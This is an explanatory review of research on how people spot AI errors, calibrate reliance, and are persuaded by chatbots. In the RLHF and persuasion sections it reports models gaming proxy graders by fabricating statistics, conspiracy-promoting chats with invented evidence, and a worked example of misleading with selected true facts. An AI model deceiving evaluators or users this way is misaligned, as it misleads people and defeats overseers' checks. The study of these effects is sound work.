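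The person is equally good at telling wrong answers from right ones in both cases. They doubt wrong answers 2.5 times as often as right ones, so their doubt multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 2.5. A doubted answer is therefore more likely to be wrong than right only if the AI is wrong more than about 29% of the time. The case for overriding the AI is even weaker on open questions, because the person and the AI can both be wrong.

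With a reliable AI, then, doubt is often a good reason to check an answer but a poor reason to override it. In the 95% example, the person would have to check 215 answers to find 25 errors, or about nine checks per error. That is excessive for film trivia but sensible for drug doses. If each check revealed the correct answer, checking would halve the share of wrong answers from 5% to 2.5%, without making any right answers wrong. Many experiments don't let participants check. In the car experiment, they could answer only "reasonable" or "overpriced".

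The same arithmetic limits what experiments can show about everyday use. Researchers often include many wrong answers so that they have enough to study. Schemmer and colleagues used an AI that was right 86% of the time, but selected examples on which it was right only half the time. If people follow 60% of wrong advice, they accept a wrong answer in 30% of all cases when half the advice is wrong, but in only 3% when 5% of it is wrong. Researchers can't simply rescale their results, because people may become more suspicious when errors are common and less watchful when they are rare.

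### Separate scores for relying on the AI and on oneself

Someone who already thinks that a hotel review is fake, and then learns that an AI agrees, may not have relied on the AI at all. A simple count of how often people follow correct advice includes them anyway. Schemmer and colleagues correct this by counting only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice. They calculate two scores:

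relative AI reliance = times the person switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ times the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = times the person kept their correct answer ÷ times the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

The researchers tested the scores with 200 people, who judged whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or fake, saw the AI's verdict and could then change their answer. Among participants who saw only the verdict, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. The researchers took the high self-reliance score as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice quite well.

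Participants switched to the AI's answer 29.6% of the time when it was right and 28.1% when it was wrong. This gives a d′, a measure of how well they distinguished right answers from wrong ones, of only about 0.04, which suggests they were mostly just reluctant to change their minds. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calculates d′ this way, using only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first.

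Reporting both scores also shows trade-offs. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples raised relative AI reliance compared with another style of explanation, but lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

Neither score covers cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. These cases matter with a sycophantic chatbot, whose agreement may discourage a mistaken user from looking further. Researchers who judge only the final outcome count these cases as over-reliance. Raees and Papangelis found that ten of the 22 experiments judged only the outcome and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. Two experiments may therefore report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

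### How much people rely, and when

Counting errors can mislead us about whether people rely too much on AI. Suppose an AI is right on 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows eight of its ten wrong answers and overrides four of its 90 right ones. They make twice as many errors by following as by overriding, so they appear to over-rely. But they score 88, and would have scored 90 by following every answer. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in published research. Teams of people and AI did worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, but most of their errors came from accepting wrong advice.

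One definition of the reliance level is the share of disagreements in which a person chooses the AI's answer over their own. The right level is that of a perfectly rational decision-maker with the same information. A person over-relies if their level is higher than this, and under-relies if it is lower. Accepting one wrong answer from the AI is not over-reliance in this sense, because the definition concerns a pattern over many decisions.

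People who follow the AI as often as they should can still lose points by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose a person and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. On 50 of them, the person knows the subject and the AI is right 30% of the time. On the other 50, the subject is unfamiliar to the person and the AI is right 90% of the time.

Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, and never following it would give 40. A rational person would follow it only on the unfamiliar questions and score 80. Someone who follows it on 40 unfamiliar questions and 30 familiar ones can expect to score 60, which is 20 points below the best possible score. Part of that shortfall comes from following the AI 70 times instead of 50, because even someone who chose all the unfamiliar questions first would score only 72 if they followed it 70 times.

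This person therefore loses 8 points by following the AI too often, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They call the other 12 points discrimination loss, because the person followed the AI on the wrong questions. They divide each loss by the most a rational person could gain from combining the two sources of answers instead of using only the better one. Here that gain is 20 points, so the losses are 0.4 and 0.6. Because the researchers measure losses in points or money, choosing the slightly worse of two almost equally good answers hardly counts as a mistake.

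Guo and colleagues applied this method to three earlier experiments. In one, participants answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. Participants did follow it more than they should have, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the reduction came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling participants to trust it less would hardly have helped.

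Another experiment used fake hotel reviews, and the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by combining their own judgement with its advice. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance on the AI closer to the right level, but it doesn't seem to have helped them choose when to rely on it.

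The method treats each decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it doesn't suit numerical estimates, where people often settle somewhere in between. It also requires researchers to estimate what a rational person could have known. When every case is different, as with written reviews, a calculation based on the observed results can assume that this person knew those results in advance. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate of the best possible score, and group similar cases together to get the lower one.

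## How well people spot errors when asked to look for them

In evaluation experiments, researchers ask participants to judge whether each answer is correct. This should make participants more watchful than everyday chatbot users, who are usually trying to get something else done and look for mistakes only as a side task, if at all. But everyday users can look things up, which many of these experiments don't allow.

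### Errors that conflict with what people have just seen

Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, gave 27 people, mostly students, a fairly easy version of the task. Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds, read a one-sentence description of it one word at a time, and decided whether the two matched. The descriptions came from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can describe images. For each of 60 photographs, the researchers picked one accurate sentence and one with an error, such as a wrong number of objects. Nobody had told the model to make these errors.

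Participants judged 84.3% of the 120 sentences correctly. They caught between 86% and 91% of the errors, depending on the type, so they must also have rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences. These rates give a d′, which measures how well people distinguish correct from incorrect output, of about 2, compared with 0.31 for people in the used-car experiment who saw only the AI's overall verdict. Judging a car's price takes some knowledge of cars, but checking how many dogs were in a photograph only requires remembering it.

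The participants also wore EEG caps, which recorded the electrical activity of their brains. When participants caught an error, their brains had responded more strongly to the false word than to words in accurate sentences. The difference appeared within about 0.3 seconds, when the response reflects attention, and again at around 0.4 seconds, when the brain fits a word's meaning to its context. It also appeared at around 0.6 seconds, a stage that researchers associate with going back over a sentence that doesn't make sense. When participants missed an error, their response to the false word didn't differ significantly from their response to accurate words at any stage.

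Zhu and colleagues suggest that fluent errors don't always trigger the mental process that checks facts. A simpler explanation is that participants had overlooked or forgotten the relevant detail of the photograph, so the false word didn't conflict with anything they remembered. That would fit the theory of epistemic vigilance, in which people notice a falsehood when it clashes with something they already believe. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

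The evidence about missed errors is also thin, because each participant missed only about seven. The researchers trained programs to classify sentences from the EEG recordings. Given a caught error and an accurate sentence, the programs could tell which was which between 85% and 98% of the time. They were close to chance at telling missed errors from accurate sentences, and at chance at telling caught errors from missed ones. The first of these chance results would fit the idea that the brain treats missed errors like accurate sentences, but then caught errors should have been about as easy to tell from missed errors as from accurate sentences. The programs probably had too few missed errors to learn from.

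### Answers that people can't compare with anything

Most chatbot answers concern things the user hasn't just seen. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) studied this more typical case with 301 people in the United States. Each participant read 40 answers from a language model, with the model's explanations, and estimated the probability that each was correct. Some saw answers by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 to multiple-choice exam questions, and others saw answers by GPT-4o mini to trivia questions. The researchers chose questions of varying difficulty for the models, which answered 50% to 63% of them correctly.

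The researchers also measured how confident each model was. For the exam questions, they used the probability that the model assigned to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and used the probability it assigned to "true".

Given one right and one wrong answer, participants would have rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a d′ of about 0.3, similar to the car experiment. Choosing by the models' own probabilities would have identified the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, a d′ of about 1. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Steyvers and colleagues call this the discrimination gap.

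They also found that the models' probabilities tracked the models' accuracy much better than participants' estimates did. This match between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. Someone who says "90%" about answers of which only 60% are correct is badly calibrated, even if they are good at ranking answers from most to least likely. On the exam questions, participants mostly overestimated the models' accuracy.

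In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and tone of the explanations. A long explanation typically ran to about 100 words and a short one to about 25 or 35. A third kind had no reasoning at all, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still in those with long explanations. But the extra text didn't help them to tell right answers from wrong ones. They would have picked the right answer 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference small enough to be chance. (Both figures are probably low because the researchers assigned the tone without regard to whether the model was confident, so "I am sure" was often misleading.)

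Both gaps narrowed when the researchers looked only at cases in which the tone happened to match the model's confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with a low probability and "I am sure" with a high one. People can evidently interpret such phrases when they are informative, but models often leave them out, as Sadi and colleagues found when they counted hedges in wrong answers.

Knowing which answers were doubtful didn't help participants answer the exam questions themselves. After rating the model's answer, they gave their own, which was the same 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Their accuracy didn't improve when the model's tone matched its confidence, because they had no better answer to replace a doubtful one, though outside the experiment they could have looked one up.

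### Preferring a doubtful answer to none

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, used newer models and everyday questions, such as whether to wash chicken before cooking it and what happens to ships in the Bermuda Triangle. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write a true and a false answer to each of 36 questions. For the false answer, they gave the model the true one and told it to write a false counterpart. Each of 599 people in the United States then rated 18 responses from what looked like a live chatbot. Most saw a mixture of true answers, false answers and refusals, while one group saw no refusals.

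Participants rated true answers about 3.9 on average and false answers about 3.1, on a scale from 1 ("not at all accurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). They could tell the two apart to some extent, but 3.1 is just above the middle of the scale, so on average they were unsure about the false answers and didn't reject them. Many of the questions touch on popular misconceptions, which could push the result either way, because some participants will have believed the misconception and others will have read an article debunking it.

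The gap between true and false answers was smaller among people with a high need for cognitive closure, meaning a strong preference for definite answers over uncertainty. The gap was 0.93 points for people one standard deviation below average in this need and 0.72 points for people one standard deviation above.

Participants also rated their satisfaction with each response. True answers averaged about 3.8 out of 5, false ones about 3.0, and refusals without a reason 1.2. Adding a reason, such as that the AI had found conflicting information, raised the average for refusals to 1.9 when the chatbot refused two of the 18 questions, but made no significant difference when it refused four.

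Nahar and colleagues conclude that people may prefer an incorrect answer to none, even when they recognise that it is less accurate. This is a little too strong, since participants who rated an answer 3.1 for accuracy may well have thought it was true. They also had good reason to be annoyed by the refusals, because all the questions had well-known answers. Refusals to answer obscure questions might have bothered them less.

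Participants rated the answers of a chatbot that sometimes refused as no more accurate than those of a chatbot that never refused. They were right in this experiment, because half the answers were false in every group.

Developers train models on ratings like these, so people's dislike of refusals could teach a model to guess, just as tests that give no credit for "I don't know" do. The model could also learn to make its wrong guesses look right.

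### Training a model on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this worry directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training a model on people's ratings. Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring an answer:

- **True correctness (R\*)** is what developers want. It takes experts with plenty of time, or a thorough set of tests, to establish.
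- **Human rating (R^human)** is whether a person with limited time judges the answer to be correct.
- **The training proxy (R^train)** is the score from an automatic grader that imitates human ratings. Developers need one because training involves far more answers than people could rate.

Training raises the proxy score and affects the other two only indirectly. A model can raise its score by being right more often or by exploiting weaknesses in the grader. If raters tend to believe answers that cite statistics, a grader that imitates them will score such answers highly. A model that learns to cite invented statistics will then raise R^train and R^human but not R\*. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry", where the U stands for "unintended".

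The researchers trained two small models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote short programs to solve set problems. For question answering, they tried a task-specific grader that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and a general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming grader approved any program that passed the problem's two simplest tests. This crude rule was a reasonable stand-in for a human evaluator, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The programming grader's verdicts correlated with human ratings at 0.59, almost as well as one person's ratings correlated with another's (0.63).

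The researchers then hired people to judge answers written before and after this training, without telling them which were which. The 35 readers were mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could consult the passage, but it was roughly 3,700 words long and they had only three minutes per answer, enough to read perhaps a fifth of it. The ten programming students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements. The researchers had already screened out ten of the original 45 readers, particularly those who agreed with the model blindly, and half of the original 20 programmers.

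| Setup | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | Evaluators' overall error rate | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific grader | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions, general grader | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Evaluators approved more answers after the models were trained, although the models were hardly more accurate. In the setup with the task-specific grader, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They seem to have found the model's wrong answers somewhat more convincing than its right ones. A greater willingness to accept answers can't alone explain the errors, because the model was right about half the time, so an evaluator who accepted everything would have been wrong only about half the time.

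The evaluators were still trying after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after its training, and programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540). Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setup, made more errors after the model's training, so the result wasn't due to a few gullible people.

The evaluators' comments show how the answers misled them. Before training, the model often contradicted itself when defending a wrong answer, for example by first arguing for option A and then ending with option B. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more relevant. For a question about free-to-read academic journals, it supported a wrong answer with figures for how many billions such journals would add to the economy. Wen and colleagues say it fabricated this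 evidence. One evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

The trained programs were more tangled, with fewer separate parts that a reader could check one at a time. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code tested it instead. One evaluator was certain a program was correct because it had passed all four tests they had written, but it passed only 26.8% of the full set.

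In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for actual correctness instead. The models became more accurate, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the proxy rewards. This suggests that the errors had become more convincing mainly because the proxy rewards were imperfect, not because of reinforcement learning itself.

### Faults in the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that this was ordinary training. They planned to build on the experiment and first ran its code for the setup with the general grader. Each of their trained models chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the original starting model published by Wen and colleagues chose B on 88.5% of questions. Chandna and colleagues looked for the cause and found several problems.

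In both question-answering setups, the model in training saw only the first few hundred tokens (words or word fragments) of each passage, because the code cut off the rest. The full passages averaged about 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened ones didn't contain enough information to answer the question. Without that information, a model can usually only guess and then defend its guess.

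The automatic grader scored each answer from the question, the two options and the model's argument. It didn't see the passage, so it couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The task-specific grader was also trained without the passages, so it couldn't learn what a correct answer looked like and could reward an argument only for sounding right.

The programming setup had milder versions of the same fault. It cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the model's programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues suggest that this limit may have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. If so, the limit, as well as the grader, may partly explain the tangled programs that misled the evaluators.

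Chandna and colleagues then repaired one of the three setups, question answering with the general grader. They gave the full passage to both the model and the grader, which required switching from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 because Llama 2 couldn't process such long texts. They also had the model reason before answering instead of after. When they had run the original code, they had reproduced the original pattern, in which the grader's score rose while accuracy slipped. After the repairs, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the score rose too.

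The newer model alone might have caused this improvement, so the researchers also tested it with the shortened passages and a grader that couldn't see the text. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that most of the improvement came from access to the passage. But accuracy no longer fell as the score rose, so the original decline may have depended partly on the older model or on whether it reasoned before or after answering.

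They didn't repeat the other two setups, though they argue that the task-specific one must have the same faults. Each run took about three days on eight high-end processors, and they had a tight academic budget.

Chandna and colleagues also didn't repeat the part of the experiment in which people judged the answers. The repaired model still got 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether those errors were more or less convincing than the ones it made before training. A model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues argue that a model probably has to learn to fool the grader before it can fool people, and they found no sign that it had. But they looked only for a rising score combined with falling accuracy, so they would not have detected a model that became both more accurate and more persuasive when wrong.

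Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were deliberate. They said human raters don't have time to check long documents either, so a grader without the passage is a realistic stand-in for a hurried person. They added that training software commonly cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts the way the leading AI developers do.

The reply is partly convincing about the grader, since people do often rate answers they can't check. But the study's own readers had the passage and three minutes to consult it, while the grader had no passage. The reply is less convincing about the model in training, because a developer who wanted correct answers would not knowingly withhold the text that contains them. An appendix to the original paper lists the grader's inputs without the passage, but the paper doesn't mention that the model saw shortened texts, and it describes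 the training as standard. Anyone reading the paper would reasonably have assumed that the model could have learned to answer correctly.

The critique mostly concerns why the trained model became so persuasive, so the evaluators' judgements are still useful evidence about people under time pressure. Screened and paid readers, with the source text in front of them, accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers from a small and now outdated model that had learned to sound plausible. The two question-answering results are weak evidence about how much ordinary training increases this problem. The programming result is less affected by the critique, but it is based on ten students and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

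### The incentive to look right

The general argument that training on approval rewards misleading answers requires only that raters sometimes approve of an answer for its length or confident tone rather than its correctness, so it doesn't depend on this experiment.

Chandna and colleagues accept this argument. They describe the incentive as "clearly true both in theory" and in practice, because it has already affected AI products trained on user feedback. They doubt only that the experiment shows how strong the effect is when the feedback comes from annotators whom developers pay to rate answers. Annotators may have instructions to check facts and time to do so, while users may click thumbs-up simply because an answer pleased them.

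Steyvers and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues both collected ratings that support the premise that people reward answers for reasons other than accuracy. Neither group trained a model on these ratings, so their results don't show how much such a model would exploit them.

The repaired experiment gives a reason to expect the effect to vary by task. When the model could read the passage and the grader could check its quotations, being right was a good way to get a high score, and accuracy rose by 23 points. When neither could see enough of the text, the model could do little except sound convincing. The incentive to mislead should therefore be weak for tasks like arithmetic, where a grader can easily check every answer, and stronger for tasks like summarising a 300-page report that no rater has time to read.

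## Whether false AI arguments persuade as well as true ones

People who accept a false answer might have accepted a true one even more readily. Truth advantage is the extent to which arguments for true claims persuade more than arguments for false ones. When researchers measure belief before and after an argument, they can calculate it as:

truth advantage = average shift towards the truth when the AI argues for it − average shift away from the truth when the AI argues against it

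If an AI moves one group 12 points towards the truth and another group 8 points away from it, the truth advantage is 4 points. A value of zero means false arguments persuade as well as true ones, and a negative value means false arguments persuade better.

An AI persuades people when it changes what they believe, but it informs them only if what it tells them is accurate. A chatbot that cites an invented satellite survey to convince a doubter that the Earth is round has persuaded them of something true but misinformed them about the evidence. Researchers therefore have to check the truth of both the conclusion and the claims supporting it.

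### Why the truth might win

If Mercier is right that people respond to the quality of arguments, true claims should have an advantage. Chatbots have also made arguments very easy to produce, so a side can no longer win just by working harder to produce more of them. This should help true claims if people can recognise good evidence.

One reply is that people in a conversation usually see only a sentence reporting the evidence, which a model can write whether or not the evidence exists. A model can also mislead without inventing anything, by presenting only the true facts that suggest a false conclusion.

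### Conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. In one of them, people rated arguments for conspiracies as stronger than arguments against them. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, so that everyone's belief could rise or fall. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a chat that typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

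In three of the experiments, the AI had permission to invent evidence. In the other, the researchers told it to use only accurate claims.

| Model | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 | 12.1 | −1.5 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 22.8% | 11.9 | 12.9 | 1.0 |
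| GPT-4o, accurate claims only | 5.9% | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.7% | 23.2 | 17.1 | −6.1 |
| Grok 4 | 82.1% | 20.9 | 18.5 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.6% | 16.1 | 25.3 | 9.2 |

When GPT-4o was free to invent evidence, its truth advantage was close to zero. Its safeguards made little difference, because the standard version tried to promote the conspiracy in 97% of conversations. The truth advantages of the three newer models ranged from negative to positive and averaged almost zero. Jones and colleagues also found little truth advantage in a separate experiment.

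Making more false claims did not clearly make a model more persuasive. Gemini's claims for the conspiracies were false more than twice as often as Claude's, yet Claude increased belief in them more. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and Gemini also argued for the conspiracy somewhat less consistently.

Arguing for the truth more often produced large shifts in belief, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The case for a conspiracy more often persuaded people that it might be true. Participants also found it more novel, rating it 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they hadn't heard before, compared with 5.1 for the case against.

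A fourth recent model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, mostly refused when the researchers told it to promote a conspiracy theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined in another 15.6%. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. Developers can therefore create a truth advantage by making a model refuse to argue for falsehoods, even if its audience couldn't have spotted them.

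After each conversation promoting a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that the AI had probably given them false information, and another chatbot rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the conversation. This result is encouraging, but few people outside an experiment get a correction within minutes, with an explicit warning and from a chatbot that has read the whole conversation. Because the researchers corrected everyone before the session ended, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

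Participants were more cautious about what they would say in public. In the experiment with the newer models, they wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the chat and rated how likely they were to post it. After hearing the case against their theory, the proportion willing to post against it rose by 22 percentage points, and the proportion willing to post in its favour fell by 24 points. After hearing the case for it, the proportion willing to post in its favour rose by about 9 points with Claude or Grok and 4 with Gemini, but any of these increases could be due to chance.

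### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracies by more than half but hardly changed its ability to argue against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the conspiracy as instructed, often because it began laying out accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the conspiracy, it retained 64% of the standard model's effect. Among conversations in which the model would have promoted the conspiracy if asked, Costello and colleagues estimated the truth advantage at about 3 points.

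The model could still raise belief in a false theory because accurate claims can add up to a misleading argument, a practice known as paltering. Suppose a chatbot wants to convince someone that the Moon landings were faked, and makes only these points:

- The astronauts' photographs of the lunar surface show a black sky with no stars.
- The American flag moves in the footage, although there is no wind on the Moon.
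- NASA can't find its original tapes of the first moonwalk.
- Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

All four statements are true, but each is about as likely if the landings happened as if they didn't, so by Bayes' rule each multiplies the odds of a hoax by roughly 1. The astronauts photographed brightly lit ground with exposures too short to pick up stars. The flag swung because they twisted its pole into the soil. Copies of the television broadcast survive, and going back to the Moon is very expensive. The chatbot has left out facts that would change the odds, such as the 382 kilograms of rock and soil that the astronauts brought home, and the reflectors they left on the Moon, which observatories still bounce laser beams off.

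Someone who looked up all four statements would find them correct, and might trust the chatbot more as a result. People can catch made-up claims by checking each claim in an argument, but to catch an omission, they have to ask what else they would expect to find if the conclusion were false.

### Why persuasive chatbots become less accurate

Political opinions, such as the view that the government should raise a tax, are rarely simply true or false. Experiments on them therefore can't measure truth advantage directly, but they can show whether accurate supporting claims persuade better than inaccurate ones.

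Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a chat of about nine minutes. The researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that 81% were accurate.

The researchers also compared ways of persuading, such as telling stories and appealing to people's moral values. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

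The same instruction made the models less accurate. The share of accurate claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would shift opinions by 15.9 points and make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average set-up in the experiments shifted opinions by 9.4 points and made fewer than six claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate.

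David Rand, who worked on both this research and the conspiracy experiments, doesn't think lies are more compelling than the truth. He told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that a chatbot that needs many facts will "run out of good ones" and have to use worse ones, which would make the falsehoods a by-product of the number of claims.

Other results support him. Hackenburg and colleagues found no evidence that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims. Training some of the models to imitate earlier persuasive conversations made their claims 4.9 points more accurate without significantly changing how well they persuaded. The researchers also told a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to use fabricated information, and it became no more persuasive. That test was weak because the instruction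 raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

Inaccurate claims may persuade people as well as accurate ones do. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders, including debating champions who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes. The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length, sent at human speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

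Across the groups of people and models, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If people had discounted the inaccurate claims, the number of accurate ones should have predicted persuasiveness better. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign persuaders to be accurate or inaccurate, but participants' ratings also suggest that they didn't discount inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". Participants' feeling of having learned a lot correlated as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

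### When people already lean towards the truth

The conspiracy experiments were fairly easy to interpret because participants started near the middle of the scale. Many people start closer to the truth, which makes it harder to measure any persuasive advantage true arguments have over false ones.

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, gave 888 people a quiz with ten two-choice questions and paid them for right answers. Some took it alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned money for winning them over. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not help.

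Participants followed Claude 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 45.7% when it argued for the wrong one. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%. These gaps overstate the advantage of true arguments, because many participants would have chosen the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Compared with them, people who heard Claude argue for the right answer were 12.2 points more accurate, and people who heard it argue for the wrong one were 15.1 points less accurate. Human persuaders changed accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction.

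Claude's truth advantage is therefore about −3 points. But people on their own got only 29.8% of the answers wrong, so Claude had much less room to raise accuracy than to lower it. It removed about 41% of the errors people would otherwise have made when it was truthful, and spoiled about 22% of the answers they would otherwise have got right when it was deceptive. By this measure, Claude was nearly twice as effective when truthful. The difference in points reflects the overall effect on accuracy, while the percentages reflect how effectively Claude changed the answers it was trying to change.

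A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, and partly different questions had similar results. From a starting accuracy of 75.3%, true arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points and false ones lowered it by 17.5 points. These changes are equivalent to correcting 34% of the wrong answers and making 23% of the right answers wrong.

Participants followed Claude's wrong answers about 1.6 percentage points less often with each question in the quiz. They didn't become significantly less willing to follow its right answers. Those who had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it also followed Claude less afterwards. They may have used the questions they could answer to judge Claude's reliability on the others, which is how Goldman thinks a track record can help a novice. But people who know more would resist wrong answers more often anyway.

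Unequal starting points may also explain an apparent advantage for falsehood in Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*. In the experiment, 589 participants gave 11,780 ratings of news headlines. They rated each headline from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict on it and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also read a short explanation by GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Honest explanations supported a correct verdict, and deceptive ones supported a wrong verdict.

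Deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. But someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move only one point towards the truth and three points away from it. If participants started out mostly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings. The researchers also hadn't planned this comparison in advance.

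Much of the deceptive effect came from the verdict itself. A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively.

Danry and colleagues also examined whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the verdict would have to be true if the explanation were. For example, manufacturers do freeze-dry some vaccines, but it doesn't follow that vaccine production is the leading cause of climate change. When the AI called a false headline true, people believed the headline 0.35 points less if the explanation was invalid than if it was valid. This is about as much as a deceptive explanation had added to belief.

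The researchers conclude that teaching people logic could protect them, but the evidence for this is mixed. If people were noticing bad logic, they should also have believed true headlines more when the arguments against them were invalid than when they were valid. Instead, their belief was 0.31 points lower with invalid arguments, although this difference could be due to chance. The experiment used only 28 headlines, so a few unusual explanations could have affected either result.

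### Conversation, topic and time

The headline experiment used fixed text, while most of the others used conversations. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatting with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message written by the same model. A conversation lets people raise objections, which should favour the truth when the other side has no good reply, but a model that is free to invent evidence can always produce a reply. The results from GPT-3's short explanations therefore probably understate how far a current chatbot can move people, towards the truth or away from it.

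How far people move also depends on the topic and on how settled their views are. Science News reports that in an experiment before national elections, chatbots arguing for candidates moved people in Canada and Poland about 10 points towards a candidate they had not favoured. They moved Americans only a few points before the contest between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, presumably because most voters had already made up their minds about the two. Among conspiracy theories, the total distance between people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it ranged from 18 points for a cover-up at Area 51, a secretive US military base, to 39 points for the theory that the 9/11 attacks were an inside job.

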